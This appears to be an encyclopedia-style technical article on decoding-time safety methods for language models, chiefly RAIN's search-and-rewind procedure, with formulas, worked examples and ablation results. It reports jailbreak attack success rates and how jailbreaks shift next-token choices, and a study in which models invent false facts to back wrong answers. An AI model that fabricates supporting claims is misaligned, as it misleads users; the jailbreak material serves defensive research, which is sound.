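# Rewindable self-evaluating decoding in language models

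## How a language model writes, and why it cannot take words back

In rewindable self-evaluating decoding, a language model stops from time to time while generating text and evaluates what it has written so far. If the evaluation is poor, it deletes part of the text and continues from an earlier point. This does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Researchers have proposed such methods mainly for safety, to prevent harmful answers without retraining the model. The best known is RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive INference), which Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) introduced.

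### One token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes those probabilities more or less even before the draw.

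The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier ones in view:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", and every probability here is also conditional on the prompt. If a model assigns "Robbing" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, "is" 0.5 after "Robbing", and "illegal" 0.3 after "Robbing is", then "Robbing is illegal" has a probability of 0.03, the product of the three. The probability of a segment, a short run of tokens that a search treats as one step, is calculated the same way.

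A language model computes each token's probability from only the tokens before it. In ordinary decoding, a token is "fixed and unalterable" once chosen, as Li and colleagues put it. The model can write "sorry, that was wrong" a few lines later, but the wrong token stays in the text and continues to influence every later probability.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, measured the errors this can cause. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state went to a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. They expected that no model could work out the answers in the computation it does for a single token. GPT-4 nevertheless began its answer with Yes or No 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40%. Many of these openings were wrong, and the models then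 made up facts to support them. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 equals 9677 (the product is 9685). Yet when the researchers showed each model only its own false claims in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%.

Accuracy on these questions was very low, 16.6% for GPT-4, but the right answer was the same throughout each set, so a habit of opening with the wrong word could greatly lower the score. More telling, the models could reject claims they had just made. Raising the temperature changed little. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering greatly reduced errors, but when they still answered wrongly, they usually supported the answer with false claims as before.

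Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer to a factual question and let them continue. On English questions whose answers run to at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, whereas a random first token lowered accuracy. The correct token came from the answer key, so the experiment shows where errors arise but not how to avoid them in practice. The evidence is thinner for longer texts. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that an unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported, with higher ratios in the larger models. This is a single-author preprint, and a hard topic would produce some of the same clustering, although Chakrabarti reduced this problem by counting only answers that mixed supported and unsupported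 claims.

Researchers disagree about how badly such errors compound. In a well-known pessimistic argument, every token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, so a 100-token text is correct only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a long one almost never. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that context largely determines most tokens and that only about 5 to 10% involve real decisions. If only ten of the 100 tokens can go wrong, the chance of a correct text rises to about 90%. The paper bases its argument on other researchers' findings and does not fit its formula to any single benchmark. If it is right, rewinding has less to repair and a better chance of working, since undoing a few bad choices would be enough.

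Harmful answers also depend on how they begin. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025), drawing on earlier measurements, reports that the probabilities of a safety-trained model and one without safety training differ mostly over the first few tokens of an answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that models that refuse nearly every harmful request at the outset usually continue a harmful answer once it has begun.

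### Changing the weights or changing the decoding

The usual remedy is more training. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the standard sequence. The model is first pre-trained to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, then given supervised fine-tuning on selected questions and answers, and finally aligned using data on what people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns from their choices to score any answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that a language model compares the answers.

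Li and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding this kind of training. RLHF needs a lot of memory because it uses four models or model parts at once (the one in training, a reference copy, the reward model and an estimator of future reward). Every change to the weights also risks overwriting something the model learned in pre-training, though they do not measure this risk. Their alternative is to leave the model frozen and change only the decoding. They point out that RLAIF already relies on a model's ability to judge answers and uses the judgments as training data. They propose using the judgments immediately, while the model is still writing the answer. However, a developer trains a model once, whereas a more elaborate decoding procedure requires extra computation for every answer.

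### Two premises

This works only if the frozen model can already produce a good answer. In support, Li and colleagues cite the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pre-training and alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a small set of examples should then be enough for fine-tuning, and collected 1,000. Li and colleagues go further and suggest that if alignment only selects among things the model can already do, a decoding procedure could make that selection without changing the weights.

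Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification" in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They found that performance in mathematics, coding and other skills keeps rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law, and that models can learn to use new knowledge after pre-training. The hypothesis may hold best for safety. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), superficial changes to a base model were enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the model still did worse than the fully aligned one on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering.

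The disagreement is partly over words, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial" precisely. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that this program is short for many difficult tasks. Some of the programs they found were only 151 kilobytes. The program may fine-tune the model or leave it frozen and steer it with a prompt, so the definition also covers decoding methods. For a model that had only been pre-trained, reaching the best performance could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes, and further training shortened it by several orders of magnitude. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, not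 harmlessness, but the result suggests a difficulty for RAIN, because an ability can be present in a frozen model and still be hard to reach.

The other premise is that a model can often recognise harm in text it would write itself. *LLM Self Defense* (2023), an early attempt to use this ability, has a language model classify a finished answer as harmful or harmless and filters out those judged harmful. This caught nearly all the harmful answers in the experiments. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that a model's internal states in harmful and harmless cases were hard to tell apart at the very start of an answer. The two separated as the text grew, but only when the researchers measured them at special marker tokens they had inserted; at the last ordinary token, the signal stayed unclear. So a model may carry information about harm that ordinary decoding does not use, and a judge that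 sees some of the answer has more to go on than one that sees only the request.

A model that can recognise a good answer may still fail to find one. Sok and colleagues report that models continue a correct opening with more confidence than a comparable wrong one. But when the models had to search for the correct opening without the answer key, they gained little because they favoured their own wrong start. A decoding method therefore needs a way to reach continuations that the model would seldom generate by itself.

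### Sampling whole answers, and searching a tree

The simplest way is best-of-N sampling, which draws N complete answers to the same prompt, has a judge score each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the winner beats a single ordinary answer at most N/(N+1) of the time by the judge's scores. Ignoring ties, this is because the single answer has a one in N+1 chance of being the best of all N+1 answers. The limit is 80% for four samples and 90% for nine, but, as Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *TreeBoN*, the computation grows in proportion to N.

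In the strict sense, rejection sampling means drawing answers one at a time until one passes a set test. Li and colleagues use "reject sampling" more loosely, for drawing many answers and having the model pick the one it rates highest. They found that even 500 draws barely improved their smallest models.

Both methods throw away whole answers, including the good parts. Suppose an answer has ten segments and each, independently, has an even chance of being harmless. Getting a fully harmless answer then takes 1,024 draws on average, or 10,240 segments. A procedure that judges each segment as it is written, and redraws only the bad ones, needs about 20. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) contains a more general proof that working in blocks takes exponentially more samples than working step by step, though the step-by-step method has to call the judge at every step. The calculation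 also assumes that the judge can assess an answer from its beginning, which reward models often cannot do. Qiu and colleagues found that reward models' scores for partial answers were a poor guide to their scores for the finished ones.

Tree search is a way of organising the step-by-step method. The root of the tree is the text already settled, each branch adds a segment, and each node is a partial answer. The search repeats a cycle:

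- *Select.* Starting at the root, follow the branches that look most promising, with some allowance for those that the search has hardly tried.
- *Expand.* At the end of the path, have the model propose several continuations.
- *Score.* Ask the judge how good the text on that path is.
- *Update.* Pass the score back up the path, so that earlier segments gain or lose standing according to what they led to.

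Methods differ in the order in which they expand and score nodes. Rewinding takes almost no extra work, because returning to an earlier node only requires dropping the tokens after it and running the model on the shorter text.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of search to reasoning in language models. Its units are "thoughts", which can be a line of arithmetic or a paragraph of planning. The model proposes several next thoughts and rates each partial solution, for instance as sure, maybe or impossible. A search algorithm then keeps the best or backs out of a dead end. One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote its reasoning straight through and 74% with a tree search that kept five candidates at each step. About 60% of the straight-through attempts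 had already failed after the first step, or the first three words. Even with 100 attempts per game, and credit if any one of them was right, the straight-through method reached only 49%.

RAIN followed in September 2023, and Li and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Like Tree of Thoughts, it looks ahead, evaluates its own output and goes back, but it searches over short segments of an ordinary reply and mostly aims for harmlessness, which is harder to evaluate. In the Game of 24, arithmetic can show whether a solution is right, and often whether a branch can still lead to one. There is no such test for harm, so the search depends on the model's own judgment of what it has written.

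The ten lines below illustrate the basic idea with a request for a music producer's home address, a prompt from the RAIN experiments. The segment wording and the verdicts are invented. The example also simplifies RAIN, which compares several branches before choosing a segment.

1. Start: the answer is empty.
2. Generate: the model writes "His home address is".
3. Judge: the same model, asked whether this text is harmful, answers that it is.
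4. Rewind: the program deletes the segment, and the answer is empty again.
5. Regenerate: the model writes "I don't have his home address,".
6. Judge: harmless, so the program keeps the segment.
7. Generate: the model adds "but his neighbours could tell you."
8. Judge: harmful.
9. Rewind: the program deletes the new segment and goes back to the comma in line 5.
10. Regenerate: the model adds "but his website lists a business contact.", judges it harmless, and the answer is complete.

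## How RAIN searches and rewinds, step by step

RAIN returns to the root of its search tree after every verdict, good or bad, whereas the ten-line example above rewinds only after a bad one. A verdict in RAIN therefore mainly affects where the search goes next. The rewind is unconditional in Li and colleagues' pseudo-code (Algorithm 1), although they introduce the method by saying that only low-scoring text needs a rewind.

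### The outer loop and the inner loop

Algorithm 1 chooses one segment. RAIN runs it repeatedly, adding the chosen segment to the text each time, until the answer is complete. Segments added by this outer loop are final, so the visible output grows from left to right, as in ordinary decoding.

The rewinding takes place in the inner loop, which tries out continuations before the outer loop commits to one. The root of its tree is the prompt plus the segments already fixed, and every other node is a segment. Each pass through the inner loop goes as follows:

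1. Start at the root and move to the child with the highest selection score (the formula comes below). Repeat this until the path reaches a leaf, a node that has no children yet.
2. Ask the model to judge the text up to and including that leaf, and turn its verdict into a score.
3. Sample the model q times from that point and attach the resulting segments to the leaf as its children.
4. Return to the root, and use the score to update the nodes on the path and some of their siblings.
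5. Check the stopping rule, and begin another pass if the search has not met it.

The root has no children when a search begins, so the first pass through the pseudo-code evaluates the text so far and collects the first candidates.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with the question "How to rob?". The first candidates are "To rob" and "For robbing". The search selects "To rob", and the model generates "a bank" and "a shop" as continuations. The self-evaluation gives a low score, so the search returns to the question and lowers the values of both "To rob" and "For robbing". It then adds a new opening, "Robbing is", which the model continues with "illegal" or "a serious". Since "Robbing is illegal" scores highest, the outer loop emits "Robbing is".

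RAIN emits only "Robbing is". The search explored "illegal" as a possible continuation, but the next search doesn't keep that word and may generate it again or generate something else. Game-playing programs often keep the part of the tree below the chosen move, but Algorithm 1, as written, starts every search from a single node.

The root also limits how far RAIN can rewind. If a harmful turn becomes apparent only after the outer loop has fixed the segment that led to it, RAIN cannot remove that segment and can only look for a harmless way to continue. Looking ahead reduces this risk, but each pass deepens the tree by at most one segment. A search of ten passes therefore looks fewer than ten segments ahead, and usually fewer still because it divides its passes among several branches.

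### What the search records about each segment

Every node has four attributes. Its *probability* is the one the language model assigned to the segment when proposing it, given all the earlier text, and it never changes. The *visit count* is the number of passes that have gone through the node, although similar siblings can add fractions to it, as explained below.

The *value* is an average. If s(X) is the score of a text X that the model has judged, then

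v = (sum of s(X) over every judged text X that begins with this path) ÷ (number of such texts)

where "this path" runs from the start of the text to the end of the segment. Suppose that a harmless verdict scores +1 and a harmful one −1, and that the model has judged "Robbing is" harmless, "Robbing is illegal" harmless and "Robbing is easy" harmful. Then "illegal" has a value of 1 and "easy" a value of −1, while "Robbing is" has a value of one third, the average of all three verdicts. Li and colleagues average in this way because the last segment is not solely responsible for a text's score. An answer that turns harmful in its fourth segment may have been heading there since its first.

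The *embedding* is a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. RAIN averages a node's embedding over the same texts as its value, so the embedding depends partly on the continuations the node has led to. The embeddings of two similar openings can therefore become less similar as the search explores them.

### Choosing which segment to try

At each branching point the search follows the candidate with the highest selection score:

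selection score = v + c · p · √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here v, p and n are the candidate's value, probability and visit count. N is the total number of visits to all candidates at that point, including this one, and c is a constant that Li and colleagues set to 2.

The value favours segments that have done well so far. A search that used value alone could settle on the first acceptable segment and miss a better one, so the rest of the formula adds a bonus for segments with few visits. The bonus is larger for segments to which the model assigns a higher probability. It shrinks with every visit to the segment, because it is divided by 1 + n, and grows slowly as the search visits the segment's siblings, because N must quadruple for √N to double. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when a segment has no visits, but one later line of the paper omits it.

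Game-playing programs have long used this rule. *Source code for keras_gym.planning.monte_carlo_tree_search*, from the reinforcement learning library keras-gym, has the same formula for tree search in general, with a trained system providing both the move probabilities and the position values. RAIN gets both from one frozen language model. The probabilities are the ones the model already computes to generate text, and the values come from its answers to a fixed prompt about whether the text is harmful.

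According to the keras-gym documentation, N counts only visits to the children, which is one fewer than the visits to their parent. Before any candidate has been visited, N is 0, so every bonus is 0, however probable the segment. If untried segments also start with a value of 0, all the candidates tie. Li and colleagues handle this case separately by starting the search with the most probable segment.

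With c = 2, the search rarely tries unlikely segments once it has found a good one. An untried segment with a probability of 0.1 has a bonus of 0.2√N, where N is the number of visits to its siblings. The bonus takes 25 visits to reach 1, the value of a segment that has received only harmless verdicts. With a probability of 0.01, it takes 2,500. But if the likely segments score −1, an untried one with a value of 0 can overtake them at once. In practice, the search explores unlikely parts of the tree mostly after bad verdicts.

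A segment's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer segments get smaller bonuses unless c is increased to compensate. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a segment of five tokens has a probability of 0.33 and one of ten tokens has a probability of 0.11.

The formula can only rank candidates that the model has generated. If q is 10, a segment with a probability of 0.1 has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in the ten draws, and one with a probability of 0.01 has about a 10% chance. RAIN can move the model's third most likely segment to first place, but a segment the model would almost never write will usually not be in the tree.

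### A worked example

Suppose the candidates after "How to rob?" are "To rob" (probability 0.6), "Please don't" (0.3), and "Robbing is" (0.1). The numbers and verdicts are invented. Untried segments have a value of 0, and the three candidates differ enough that a verdict on one does not affect the others. The table shows the selection scores before each pass except the first, which collects the candidates.

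| Pass | "To rob" | "Please don't" | "Robbing is" | Segment chosen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "To rob" (most probable) | −1 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | "Please don't" | +1 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 1.42 | 0.28 | "Please don't", then a child | +1 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.35 | 0.35 | "Please don't", then a child | … |

After the first pass, "To rob" has a value of −1 and one visit, and N is 1. Its selection score is −1 + 2 × 0.6 × √1 ÷ 2, or −0.4. "Please don't" and "Robbing is" have no visits, so their scores are 2 × 0.3 × √1 ÷ 1, or 0.6, and 2 × 0.1 × √1 ÷ 1, or 0.2. The search tries "Please don't" next, and the model judges it harmless. N is now 2, and the scores become about −0.15 for "To rob", 1.42 for "Please don't" and 0.28 for "Robbing is".

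At this point "To rob" and "Please don't" have one visit each, and RAIN chooses between them by visit count. The third pass goes through "Please don't" to one of its children, perhaps "do that", and the model again judges the text harmless. "Please don't" now has two visits and a value of 1, so RAIN would emit it if the search stopped here. Greedy decoding would have written "To rob", and ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 would have done so 60% of the time.

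If the verdict on the third pass had been harmful, the value of "Please don't" would have dropped to 0, the average of +1 and −1, and its selection score to 0.35, level with "Robbing is". An opening that seemed fine can quickly lose its lead if the text that follows it is harmful.

Suppose instead that every continuation of "Please don't" gets +1. The search then keeps choosing it until the fifteenth pass, when the growing bonus for "To rob" sends the search back there. After 20 passes it has still not tried "Robbing is". The search returns to a segment the model has already judged harmful before it tries an unlikely one, because the bonus for "To rob" starts out six times as large as the bonus for "Robbing is". The model's preferences, which RAIN is meant to correct, still strongly influence what the search explores.

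### Candidates that mean the same thing

Sampling the same model several times often produces near-paraphrases, such as "To rob" and "For robbing". Evaluating each one separately would waste model passes, so RAIN also applies part of one segment's score to its siblings.

After each pass, the search compares every segment on the path with its siblings, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings (1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated). If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the sibling receives a share of the new score s. In the paper this is Equation 2, which can be written as

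w = γ · similarity

new v = (v · n + w · s) ÷ (n + w)

new n = n + w

The constant γ is 0.2, so even a perfect paraphrase counts as just a fifth of a visit. If a sibling has four visits, a value of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.9, and the segment on the path scores −1, then w is 0.18 and the sibling's value falls to about 0.44. Li and colleagues say the threshold and the small γ are meant to prevent large updates based on inaccurate embeddings.

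However, γ does not protect a sibling without visits in this way. With n = 0, the formula reduces to w · s ÷ w, which is s, so the sibling takes on the whole score however small γ and the similarity are, as long as the similarity passes the threshold. If "For robbing" is untried when "To rob" scores −1, its value also becomes −1. The paper's illustration appears to give it −0.5 instead, which would follow from the formula only if "For robbing" already had a value of 0 and a visit count equal to w, at most 0.2. The illustration may just be schematic, but the two versions differ in how quickly the search abandons a segment it has never evaluated.

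The effect is large in the worked example. If "For robbing" replaces "Please don't", with the same probability of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.9 to "To rob", its selection score after the first evaluation is −0.45 instead of 0.6. "To rob" scores −0.35 and "Robbing is" scores 0.22, so the search tries "Robbing is" next and, as intended, avoids spending a pass on a paraphrase. But similar wording is a poor guide to harm when a single word reverses the meaning, as in "Robbing is easy" and "Robbing is wrong". If the embeddings placed those two close together, a bad evaluation of one could lower the other's score before it had been evaluated. The other's borrowed visit count would be so small that one real evaluation could largely correct the error, but the search might never return to it.

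Because of the updates, a segment's value may also include evaluations of text that the segment never led to, so it is not quite a pure average over the segment's own continuations.

Sharing verdicts does not help when all the candidates are bad. If the model has proposed only variants of "To rob", the search can score each as harmful but has no better candidate to choose. RAIN handles this case with dynamic node addition. When choosing among a node's children, the search computes the variance of their embeddings, a measure of how widely they are spread. If the variance is very small and the values are all low, it adds another child.

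Both conditions are necessary. If the children have similar meanings but high values, any of them will do. If their values are low but their meanings vary, the search already has different directions to explore and may only need more passes. In the paper's illustration, "To rob" and "For robbing" meet both conditions, and the new child is "Robbing is". It has the highest value of the three even though the model has not yet judged it, which is consistent with a starting value of 0. The new child still comes from the same model continuing the same text, so it could well be another paraphrase. Adding children gives the model more chances to produce something different, but does not make any one attempt more likely to do so.

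Both mechanisms depend on a second language model, Sentence-BERT, which RAIN uses to compute the embeddings. Reimers and Gurevych published it in 2019 for comparing the meanings of sentences. It is small next to the models RAIN was built for, and it neither writes any of the answer nor judges whether the text is harmful. Li and colleagues list among RAIN's advantages over RLHF that it "eliminates the need for maintaining additional models", and they make the stronger claim that alignment by RAIN is entirely self-contained. The first claim is true of the judge, since RAIN needs no reward model and no training, but neither claim is true of the method as a whole.

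### When the search stops and what it emits

Three settings determine when a search ends: a minimum number of passes, a maximum number, and a value threshold V. Once the search has made the minimum number of passes, it stops as soon as the most-visited candidate at the root has a value of at least V. If that never happens, it stops at the maximum. In both cases RAIN emits the candidate with the most visits.

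*Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025), which presents a competing method, gives 0.8 as RAIN's default for V. Its translation comparison runs RAIN with a minimum of 10 passes and a maximum of 20, which may be typical settings. In the worked example, if "Please don't" continues to receive +1, it has nine visits and a value of 1 after ten passes, and the search ends. Without the minimum, a single +1 would be enough to end the search, and that verdict might be wrong.

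A segment can pass a threshold of 0.8 even if some of its continuations are harmful. For example, a segment with nine verdicts of +1 and one of −1 passes because they average exactly 0.8. Emitting that segment does not emit its continuations, so the next search can still steer away from the harmful one. But because the value is an average over a segment's continuations, it can hide a rare but serious failure.

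RAIN chooses a segment by visit count, even though each candidate already has a value. Li and colleagues reason that the two go together, since the search keeps returning to segments with high values. The visit count also reflects how well the search has tested a segment. A segment that received +1 on its only visit has a value of 1, while one with eight harmless verdicts and one harmful verdict has a value of 0.78 but is backed by much more evidence.

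The paper describes this last step in two ways. Algorithm 1 always takes the most-visited candidate, but the accompanying explanation describes a random draw in which each candidate's probability is proportional to its visit count. The difference matters for safety because a random draw can emit text that the model has judged harmful. For example, if "To rob" has one visit and "Please don't" has nine, a random draw emits "To rob" one time in ten, while Algorithm 1 always emits "Please don't".

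If RAIN reaches its maximum number of passes without finding an acceptable segment, it emits the most-visited candidate, however low its value, rather than switching to a refusal or leaving the answer unfinished. Suppose that all three candidates in the worked example score −1 every time and that the search adds no others. Their values are then equal, so only the bonuses separate them, and the visits divide in proportion to their probabilities. After 20 passes, the candidates have 12, 6 and 2 visits, and RAIN emits "To rob", as greedy decoding would. With the random draw, it would select the candidates 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, matching ordinary sampling.

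RAIN departs from the model's own ranking only where the judge scores candidates differently, so a judge that approves of everything, or gives every text the same score for some other reason, also leaves that ranking unchanged. If the judge cannot tell harmful from harmless text, the search uses extra computation without making the output safer. A judge that mistakes each for the other would steer the search towards harmful text.

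RAIN needs a lot of computation because it repeats the search for every segment. For a 100-token answer split into five-token segments, the outer loop runs 20 times. With 10 to 20 passes per search, the model evaluates itself 200 to 400 times. Each pass also generates q candidate segments, most of which never appear in the answer.

The translation comparison gives measured figures. The researchers ran RAIN on LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and replaced the question about harm with one about the accuracy of a translation. They tried four pairs of limits in order to bring RAIN's token use close to that of their own method:

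| Minimum and maximum passes | Average tokens generated per translation |
|---|---|
| 6 and 12 | 6,575 |
| 8 and 16 | 8,972 |
| 10 and 20 | 13,401 |
| 12 and 24 | 17,291 |

Doubling both limits multiplied the number of tokens by 2.6. These figures come from one task and one model, and a harmlessness search may stop earlier or later. Still, raising the limits is a direct way to make the search more thorough by using more computation.

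### How much the separate parts contribute

Li and colleagues tested the refinements in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see how much worse it performs. They used LLaMA-2-chat 13B, a chat model with 13 billion parameters, and measured the attack success rate, the share of jailbreaks that obtained a harmful answer. They removed the parts one after another without restoring the earlier ones:

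| Version of RAIN | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 19% |
| Without the similarity update | 22% |
| Also without dynamic node addition | 25% |
| Also without the exploration bonus | 27% |

Each removal made the model easier to attack, but only by two or three percentage points. In a test with 100 prompts, that would be a difference of two or three answers, so the ranking of the parts is uncertain. The order of removal may also matter. The experiment measured the exploration bonus only in a version without the other two parts, and the bonus might have a larger or smaller effect in the complete method.

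The small effect of the exploration bonus is consistent with the arithmetic above. When a segment scores −1, an untried segment with a value of 0 outranks it even without a bonus. The bonus matters mainly when the search has already found something acceptable and could still find something better, but that improvement is less important if the aim is only to avoid harm.

The version in the third row omits the similarity update and dynamic node addition, the only steps that use Sentence-BERT's embeddings, so it needs no second model. Its attack success rate was 25%, against 19% for the complete method. RAIN can therefore run on the language model alone, though it is somewhat less safe on this test. Even the version in the last row still judges its own text, rewinds and favours segments with high values, so the ablation does not show how much each of the three contributes.

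## How a model scores its own unfinished text

RAIN's search depends on scores for unfinished answers, which the worked examples above took as given. Some methods get such scores by asking the model a question. Others use its next-token probabilities or the internal values it computes to produce those probabilities.

### Asking the model

In RAIN, Li and colleagues give the model a prompt that starts "Determine if the assistant's response is harmful", followed by the conversation so far and two options, A and B. Choosing "harmless" scores +1 and choosing "harmful" scores −1. They then repeat the prompt with the two labels swapped and average the scores. The result is +1 or −1 if the model makes the same judgment both times, and 0 if it picks the same letter both times, since that letter now stands for the opposite judgment.

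The swap protects against a model's preference for one of the letters, but it can also hide weak evidence. Suppose a text gives the model evidence of 0.5 towards "harmful" and the model has a preference of 1 for the letter A, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers). When A means "harmful", the log-odds of "harmful" are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the model answers "harmful". When A means "harmless", they are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and it answers "harmless". RAIN averages the two answers, so it records 0, as it does whenever the preference is stronger than the evidence. Averaging the log-odds would have given 0.5, which removes the preference for A and keeps the evidence.

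The prompt contains the whole definition of what the developer wants, so changing the goal only requires changing the wording. To test truthfulness, Li and colleagues ask whether the answer is truthful and define subjective speculation as dishonest. For film reviews, they add "neutral" as option C, which stays in place while "positive" and "negative" switch places. The model isn't told that the response is unfinished or that it wrote the response itself.

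This kind of judge needs no labelled data, but it needs two questions per verdict, so the 200 to 400 evaluations estimated above for a 100-token answer become 400 to 800 questions.

In *Think Twice, Generate Once*, Phan, Li and Lei (2025) have the model judge its own text by completing a sentence. Their method, Progressive Self-Reflection, places the text generated so far between "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful. The text" and "is", then compares the probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. The more probable word is the verdict, and a tie counts as harmless. A single pass gives both probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write either word. With a check every 32 tokens, a 100-token answer needs three checks.

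The paper describes two layouts that require different amounts of computation. In the formula, the text sits in the middle of the sentence, so the model has to process it again at every check. Elsewhere, Phan and colleagues append the question to the answer. This takes less computation, since a model normally stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens and would only have to process the question.

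Progressive Self-Reflection compares the probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless", which preserves weak evidence that RAIN can lose by choosing between letters. But it always presents the two words in the same order and doesn't swap labels as RAIN does, so a general bias towards either word affects every verdict.

To test this comparison, Phan and colleagues divided the probability of "harmful" by the sum of the two probabilities and plotted the result for several datasets. Two instruction-tuned models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, clearly separated harmful requests from school mathematics and other ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, which had only been pre-trained, separated them less sharply but still reasonably well, which supports the premise that a model can recognise harm without safety training. The test is fairly easy, however, because the datasets also differ in topic, so a model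 could distinguish a bomb recipe from an arithmetic problem by subject alone. A rewinding decoder has the harder task of distinguishing the recipe from a refusal to provide it.

The verdict requires no labelled data, but Phan and colleagues also train a small network on prompts from harmful and harmless sets to predict how many checks a prompt needs.

### Comparing two sets of token scores

*Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's logits rather than asking it a question. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. At each step, the method runs the model twice, once normally and once without the user's prompt. The second run sees only the word "Assistant:" and the tokens written so far. The idea is that a jailbreak in the prompt can't influence the second run directly,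 so the model is more likely to continue as its safety training taught it to.

How much the second run counts depends on a measure that Liu and colleagues call the Competitive Index. They argue that a jailbreak sets a model's training to be helpful against its training to be harmless, so that "Sure" and "Sorry" both become plausible next words. They therefore count how many tokens it takes, starting with the most probable, to reach a fixed total probability, and divide this count by the highest count found on harmless prompts. An index above 1 means the model is choosing among more candidates than it did for any of the harmless prompts.

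The formula that combines the two runs simplifies to

c = σ(S₁ − S₂ − S_max · B)

new logit = (1 − c) · logit with the prompt + c · logit without it

where S₁ and S₂ are the candidate counts with and without the prompt, S_max is the highest harmless count, B is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose S_max is 20 and B is 0.5. If both runs have four candidates, c is almost 0 and nothing changes. If a jailbreak raises the first count to 60 while the second is 15, c is almost 1 and the run without the prompt takes over. The change from 0.1 to 0.9 takes only four or five candidates, so c works much like a switch.

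The second run applies only to the first 30 tokens. On two 7-billion-parameter models, the average time per token was 1.04 times that of ordinary decoding. The method needs harmless prompts to set S_max, but no examples of harm.

The warning sign was much clearer in some models than in others. Liu and colleagues found that under AutoDAN, an automated way of writing jailbreaks, 82.73% of index values for Vicuna-7B were more than twice the harmless maximum, compared with 1% for Gemma-1.1-7B. The share of AutoDAN prompts rejected rose from 45.5% to 76.3% for Vicuna but only from 22% to 34% for Gemma. The researchers counted any answer containing a listed phrase, such as "illegal" or "As a", as a rejection, so some of these answers may not have been refusals.

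The second run, which Liu and colleagues call self-evaluation, changes which token comes next. It doesn't evaluate the text or produce a score that could trigger a rewind.

### Classifying the model's activations

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The model has already computed them in order to write, so a probe can add very little computation, though it needs training on examples of what to detect.

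Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, take the activations at the last token and use them as an embedding of the whole text. They fitted a classifier to about two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity, counting any comment with a rating above zero as toxic. The classifier is a flat boundary between the toxic and non-toxic embeddings. They calculated it directly from the averages of the two groups and their spread, with no gradual training. A text's margin is its distance from the boundary, positive on the non-toxic side:

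margin = w · (g − b) ÷ ‖w‖

Here g is the text's embedding, b is the midpoint between the two averages, and w is the direction that separates the groups.

Their method, Self-disciplined Autoregressive Sampling (SASA), calculates this margin for the text with each likely next token added. A softmax turns the margins into shares that sum to 1, and SASA adds β times each share to that token's logit. If one token has a share of 0.03 and another 0.02, a β of 500 adds 5 more to the first token's logit than to the second's, which multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by about 150. A β of 10 raises those odds by about a tenth. Ko and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best trade-off between a high expected share and staying close to the model's original probabilities, with β setting the balance.

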